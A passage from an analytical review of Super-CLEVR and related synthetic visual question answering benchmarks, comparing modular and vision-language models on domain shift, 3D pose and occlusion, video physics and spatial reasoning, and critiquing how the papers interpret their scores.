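All five models' scores on co-1 and co-2 are within two points of their scores on hard images. This is probably because the co-1 and co-2 images have the textures of the hard set, while the co-0 images do not. Li and colleagues don't give this explanation, which is only an inference from their numbers.

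Two other patterns support it. The first is the direction of the losses. NSVQA lost 14 points when it was trained on random colours and tested on co-1, but nothing when it was trained on co-1 and tested on random colours. The colour pairings should have had the opposite effect, because a model that has seen every vehicle in every colour should cope well when some pairings become more common, while a model that has mostly seen certain pairings should struggle when they become random. Textures would produce the pattern NSVQA showed, because models trained on hard images did about as well on easier ones.

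The concept distribution experiment also seems to have used hard images. Every model has the same score, to two decimal places, when trained and tested on the balanced set as when trained and tested on the hard set. This doesn't undermine that experiment, because the images were presumably hard throughout, but it suggests that Li and colleagues did not use the standard images for every factor.

If the inference is right, only the comparison between co-1 and co-2 tests compositionality cleanly, since both would have textures and differ only in which colours go with which vehicles. In that comparison, NSVQA and P-NSVQA lose about 1% of their accuracy, and the other three models lose 5% to 6%. These results would strengthen the case for P-NSVQA and reverse the paper's finding that NSVQA is less robust than the non-modular models on this factor. Anyone who wants to check would probably have to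 ask Li and colleagues or render new images, because their repository offers one set of images and three versions of the questions, one for each level of redundancy.

### Photographs and other datasets

Li and colleagues say their main limitation is that the data are synthetic. They describe Super-CLEVR as a diagnostic tool, say that models should also be tested on real data, and call for better controlled and balanced collections of photographs. They used photographs to check only the effect of redundancy. For this they took GQA, a dataset of photographs with generated questions and programs, removed steps from the programs, and turned the programs back into questions.

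| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Points lost after removing all removable steps |
|---|---|---|
| mDETR | 61.67% | 14.56 |
| NSCL | 56.13% | 2.59 |
| NSVQA | 39.58% | 7.02 |
| P-NSVQA | 39.66% | 5.78 |

The modular models again lose less accuracy, as Li and colleagues predicted. But P-NSVQA starts so far behind mDETR that its accuracy on the original questions is lower than mDETR's after the drop, 47.11%. mDETR loses 24% of its starting accuracy and P-NSVQA loses 15%, a much smaller gap than on Super-CLEVR.

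The NSCL results that the Super-CLEVR paper reports for this test may come from an adapted version of the model. The test comes from an earlier paper by the same group. *Calibrating Concepts and Operations* (Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2021) adapted NSCL to photographs by letting it learn how much weight to give each concept and each step of a program. Ordinary NSCL scored 47.01% on GQA and the adapted model 56.13%. The adapted model's losses at every stage of the test match those in the Super-CLEVR paper for NSCL, although a footnote there describes the model as the version without calibration. The test also favours the adapted model until the last stage, when every removable step is gone, because it removes steps in the order of that model's own weights, least important first.

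A more basic problem is that a loss on this test can be interpreted in two ways. In 2021, Li and colleagues took the larger losses of non-modular models as a sign that they "can more effectively utilize the information in adjectives and relationships". Two years later, much the same result was treated as a lack of robustness. Both interpretations are possible because the test removes every filter and relation that can be removed without breaking the program, whether or not the answer depends on it. A model that ignored all adjectives would lose no accuracy when they were removed. Super-CLEVR's generator identifies which details are redundant, so a loss there is easier to interpret.

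Evidence from other groups is mixed. *Domain-robust VQA with diverse datasets and methods but no target labels* (Zhang, Maidment and colleagues, 2021) tested models trained on CLEVR on CLEVR images redrawn in two artistic styles. NSCL did best on one style, with 71.0%, and another modular model, TbD, did best on the other, with 70.4%. LXMERT, a pretrained transformer, scored 50.6% and 58.0%. This is the opposite of Super-CLEVR's result for visual complexity, although a new artistic style is a different kind of change from added parts and textures. The modular models' advantage was also unstable, as TbD scored only 36.3% in another restyling experiment.

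When Zhang and colleagues trained models on one existing dataset and tested them on another, LXMERT usually kept more of its accuracy than MAC, the only other model in that comparison. LXMERT scored 50.5% on GQA after training on VQA v2, a large collection of questions about photographs, against 58.2% after training on GQA itself. MAC scored 32.0%, against 44.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that LXMERT benefited from its pretraining, which included data from both datasets. They class MAC as a hybrid of the two approaches, but it does not run an explicit program, so the comparison provides little evidence about models like NSVQA.

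More recent work supports NSVQA's separation of recognition from reasoning. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on simple tasks, such as adding handwritten numbers, and found that the models failed when the test images held more objects than the training images. A system that used a vision-language model only to recognise the objects, then applied the rules exactly, was consistently more accurate on the new images. Two other systems that separate the stages, but leave the reasoning to a language model or to code a language model writes, stayed accurate on some tasks but not others.

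## Later tests in 3D, in motion and on large vision-language models

Super-CLEVR left open whether the modular models lost accuracy on complex images because of their reasoning or their object recognition. Xingrui Wang, one of its authors, later led three more datasets in Yuille's group, all using the same 21 vehicle models. The first directly addresses that question.

### Parts, poses and occlusion

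*3D-Aware Visual Question Answering about Parts, Poses and Occlusions* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) kept Super-CLEVR's scenes but changed the questions. The questions in the resulting dataset, Super-CLEVR-3D, are about a vehicle's parts, its pose (the direction it faces) and occlusion (which objects hide others). None of them contains redundant steps.

They also built PO3D-VQA, a modular model that runs programs on probabilities, as P-NSVQA does, but recognises objects by fitting 3D shapes to the image. It has one shape for each of the five vehicle categories, with learned visual features attached to the surface. It renders a shape at a trial position and angle, compares the result with the features that a network extracts from the image, and adjusts the position and angle to get the closest match. Projecting the fitted shape onto the image then locates the doors and wheels and shows which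 vehicle is in front.

An intermediate version estimates poses with P-NSVQA's ordinary detector but finds parts by projection.

| Model | Parts | Poses | Occlusion of objects | Occlusion of parts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 38.24% | 67.82% | 51.41% | 44.66% | 50.53% |
| mDETR | 41.52% | 71.76% | 64.99% | 50.47% | 55.72% |
| P-NSVQA | 50.61% | 87.78% | 65.80% | 53.35% | 64.39% |
| P-NSVQA with projection | 56.30% | 86.70% | 70.70% | 58.90% | 68.15% |
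| PO3D-VQA | 71.85% | 86.40% | 76.90% | 67.40% | 75.64% |

The last three models reason in the same way, so the differences between their results come from recognition. Better recognition adds 21 points on questions about parts but makes no difference on questions about pose, which only require a choice between four directions. This supports the Super-CLEVR slides' explanation that the modular models' weak point was their object recogniser. It doesn't prove that explanation, because these models were all trained and tested on the same kind of image, whereas the earlier losses occurred under a domain shift.

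In one small experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the test scenes by rendering 100 images with airplanes at different heights, whereas every vehicle in the training images stands on the ground. They tested PO3D-VQA on these images without retraining its pose estimator, and it answered 90.33% of the questions about height and 78.89% of those about depth correctly.

There is much less evidence on real images. Wang and colleagues pasted photographed vehicles onto photographed backgrounds and show a few examples that PO3D-VQA answered correctly, but they give no accuracy figure. They attribute this to the shortage of photographs with 3D labels, and note that flexible objects such as the human body would be harder to model than a bus.

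### Moving vehicles

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced DynSuperCLEVR in *Compositional 4D Dynamic Scenes Understanding with Physics Priors for Video Question Answering*. It puts the vehicles in two-second videos with more realistic textures and photographed backgrounds. Factual questions are about speed, acceleration and collisions. For predictive questions, the model is given the first 30 of 120 frames and must predict whether a collision will follow. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if one vehicle had started with a different speed or acceleration. The last two types are true-or-false, so guessing should get about half of them right.

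The group's new model, NS-4DPhysics, extends PO3D-VQA's matching procedure to video. In each frame *t*, it looks for the position *T* and rotation *R* of each object that maximise

$$p(F_t \mid T_t, R_t)\; q(T_t, R_t \mid \hat{T}_{t-1}, \hat{R}_{t-1})$$

The first term measures how well the rendered shape fits the frame's features, *F*. The second measures how close the object is to the position a physics engine predicts from the previous frame's estimate. To answer a predictive or counterfactual question, the model runs the physics engine forward from its estimates.

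| Model | Factual | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 44.07% | 54.94% | 51.54% |
| PO3D-VQA | 61.22% | 65.33% | 62.24% |
| InternVideo, fine-tuned | 51.07% | 54.74% | 59.18% |
| PLLaVA | 54.61% | 67.52% | 73.47% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 55.50% | 56.93% | 58.16% |
| NS-4DPhysics | 87.70% | 85.71% | 74.51% |

NS-4DPhysics is far ahead on the first two question types. On counterfactual questions, it leads PLLaVA, a video-language model not trained on this dataset, by one point. That lead amounts to about one question, because the test set has only 100 videos and the dataset averages less than one counterfactual question per video.

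The published averages also rank PLLaVA too low. They put PO3D-VQA second at 62.93% and PLLaVA third at 59.24%, but PO3D-VQA's average weights the three question types equally, while PLLaVA's appears to weight them by number of questions. With equal weights, PLLaVA averages 65.2% and comes second.

Wang and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o's video input with a written description of the scene as NS-4DPhysics had reconstructed it. GPT-4o's accuracy on factual questions rose to 65.49%, still 22 points below what NS-4DPhysics achieved from the same reconstruction, so poor recognition was only part of its problem. The description did not help with the other two question types, but for those NS-4DPhysics had a simulator and GPT-4o did not. A simulator works unusually well on this dataset because a physics engine also generated the videos. Wang and colleagues report no results on real footage and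 describe the extension to real images as ongoing work.

### Position and orientation together

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested large vision-language models in *Spatial 457*. Their dataset, usually written Spatial457, has 1,000 artificial images and about 28,000 questions, grouped into levels that each add a requirement. Questions at the first level are about one object, those at the second are about several, and those at the third are about left and right from the camera's viewpoint. The fourth level adds either occlusion or pose. The fifth requires "6D" reasoning, which combines an object's position in three dimensions with its rotation in three. Some questions at this level ask what is to the right of a vehicle from the vehicle's point of view, and others ask whether it would hit something if it drove forward.

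| Type of question | Random guessing | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-VL-7B | PO3D-VQA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 33.05% | 74.46% | 73.26% | 68.24% | 71.96% | 86.46% | 89.97% |
| Several objects | 32.77% | 62.88% | 62.54% | 57.40% | 61.44% | 82.55% | 86.83% |
| Left/right in image | 33.47% | 56.14% | 54.49% | 54.19% | 55.34% | 80.64% | 84.95% |
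| Occlusion | 22.04% | 48.40% | 47.65% | 30.84% | 27.87% | 70.49% | 82.76% |
| Pose | 18.99% | 42.41% | 43.67% | 38.40% | 34.29% | 81.40% | 84.95% |
| Collision | 21.02% | 38.41% | 41.19% | 35.34% | 36.58% | 68.12% | 81.82% |
| 6D relation | 19.41% | 37.01% | 39.36% | 33.48% | 33.75% | 71.06% | 79.94% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that all the models are weak at 3D reasoning. Their measure is the share of its accuracy that a model keeps when a question requires one more ability. But the score for random guessing also drops by about a third between the third level and the fourth, which their measure doesn't account for. An alternative, not used in the paper, is to calculate how far a model gets from chance towards a perfect score. GPT-4o gets 62% of the way on single objects, 34% on left and right, 34% on occlusion, 29% on pose and 22% on both of the hardest types. For both GPT-4o and Gemini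 1.5 Pro, most of the decline comes before any question requires 3D reasoning. The paper's conclusion fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-7B better, since they scored only slightly above chance on occlusion.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PO3D-VQA's high scores cannot be fairly compared with those of other models, because they trained it on 20,000 other images from the same generator.

The artificial images had a clear advantage for studying pose. Wang and colleagues found that in two standard collections of real scenes, SUN-RGBD and nuScenes, more than 70% of objects face one predominant direction. The directions are balanced in Spatial457, which revealed that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "front" too often.

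This is also the only one of the three datasets with a scored test on photographs. Wang and colleagues marked objects in SUN-RGBD photographs with red boxes and asked about their pose. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 40.50%, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 38.75%, and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 26.50%, while people scored 92.64%. The models' difficulty with pose was therefore not caused by artificial images. The photograph test did not cover occlusion, collisions or 6D relations.

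### Do scores carry over to photographs?

Yuille's group made a broader comparison in *Perceptual Taxonomy* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested newer models on 4,544 artificial images and 1,258 photographs. The artificial images show detailed indoor and outdoor scenes made with a game engine. Many questions are about what an object is made of or could be used for, such as which object would serve as a stepstool.

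| Model | Artificial images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.71% | 77.97% |
| GPT-5 | 49.63% | 70.70% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.79% | 64.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.78% | 51.65% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 31.14% | 56.15% |

Every model in the table did better on photographs. The artificial set ranks the top three models correctly but not the last two. The two sets also differ in ways other than realism. Existing vision models located the objects in the photographs, so objects that are hard to recognise may have been left out of the questions. The artificial scenes had exact records of everything in them, and their camera positions were random.

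Artificial data may be more useful for teaching models than for predicting their scores. When Lee and colleagues added one worked example from an artificial scene to the prompt, GPT-5's accuracy on the hardest type of question about photographs rose from 59.18% to 64.78%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 63.67% to 65.90%. The baseline had no example, so some of the gain may come from seeing any worked example. *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that training on artificial counting images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a counting test with real images from 87.98% to 90.22%.

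### Super-CLEVR as an unfamiliar test set

Other researchers have mostly used Super-CLEVR differently, training a model on CLEVR's blocks and then using the vehicles to check whether it has learned something general.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-V*, did this with reinforcement training, which has a model try several answers and rewards the correct ones. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, to count objects in CLEVR scenes. After 100 training steps, which cost $2.62, its accuracy on a set of Super-CLEVR counting questions rose from 48.0% to 82.5%. They report that it outperformed a model with 72 billion parameters.

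In *Reason-RFT*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers or worked solutions. They trained models on 35,000 questions from CLEVR-Math, a dataset of arithmetic problems about CLEVR scenes, and tested them on 1,000 questions from CLEVR-Math and 1,000 from Super-CLEVR.

| Training | 2B model, CLEVR-Math | 2B model, Super-CLEVR | 7B model, CLEVR-Math | 7B model, Super-CLEVR |
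|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 32.0% | 98.6% | 42.1% |
| Supervised, answers only | 96.2% | 39.2% | 95.0% | 33.9% |
| Supervised, worked solutions | 85.5% | 46.5% | 87.3% | 42.4% |
| Reinforcement only | 98.4% | 44.8% | 99.4% | 53.0% |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement | 96.8% | 51.2% | 95.6% | 51.0% |

Reinforcement training gave the best Super-CLEVR results for both model sizes, although the smaller model first had to be trained on worked solutions. Training the larger model on answers alone made it worse at questions about vehicles than it was before training.

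These results show that some training methods carry over better than others, but not what made the task difficult for the models, because the shapes, object names and visual complexity all change between CLEVR and Super-CLEVR. Chen and colleagues may have changed the colours too, since the name of their training set suggests that it came from CLEVR's colour-swap experiment.

In Tan and colleagues' test, the questions changed as well. About a quarter of their Super-CLEVR questions mix addition and subtraction, which the training questions never did. The 2B model scored 36.8% on these after supervised training on worked solutions and 5.2% after reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning did better on the familiar question types, where only the images were new, scoring 58.0% against 49.7% for supervised training. The overall scores were close despite these differences, at 46.5% for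 supervised training and 44.8% for reinforcement learning.

Even before any training, the same 2B model scored 48.0% in R1-V and 32.0% in Reason-RFT, so the two papers evidently measure accuracy on Super-CLEVR differently.

It is also unclear how far such gains extend. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested open-source models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and further trained to reason about images. Across 13 spatial benchmarks, they showed no general improvement over the base model.

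### Current models

The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published scores on CLEVR-Ref+, Super-CLEVR or Spatial457. The vision-language models in the Spatial457 table date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems. The best evidence for those comes from other tests.

Large vision-language models now count objects fairly reliably. In the November 2026 update of the *Object Counting Benchmark* from Roboflow, a computer-vision company, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3%.

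Spatial reasoning looked weaker in the most recent tests, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 50.0% on a spatial visualisation task where people score about 79%. *SpatiaLab* (2026) found that vision-language models' errors on realistic scenes were concentrated in occlusion, consistent judgements of scale, and multi-step navigation. The *CVT-Bench Results Dashboard*, which covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 among others, reports an average loss of 15.6% when models reason about a scene from a different viewpoint. Models also struggled with occlusion and viewpoint in the group's own tests.

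None of these scores separately measures the failures that CLEVR-Ref+ and Super-CLEVR revealed, such as trouble with ordinals and shared attributes, or reliance on redundant detail. The closest evidence on referring expressions comes from ReferFlow, where GPT-5.6 Sol often identified the right object after making a mistake at an earlier step.

Question redundancy is the only one of Super-CLEVR's four factors that a tester could vary again without rendering new scenes. mDETR's large drop in accuracy appeared only after training on highly redundant questions, so to repeat the test properly, the tester would first have to fine-tune a current model on those questions.
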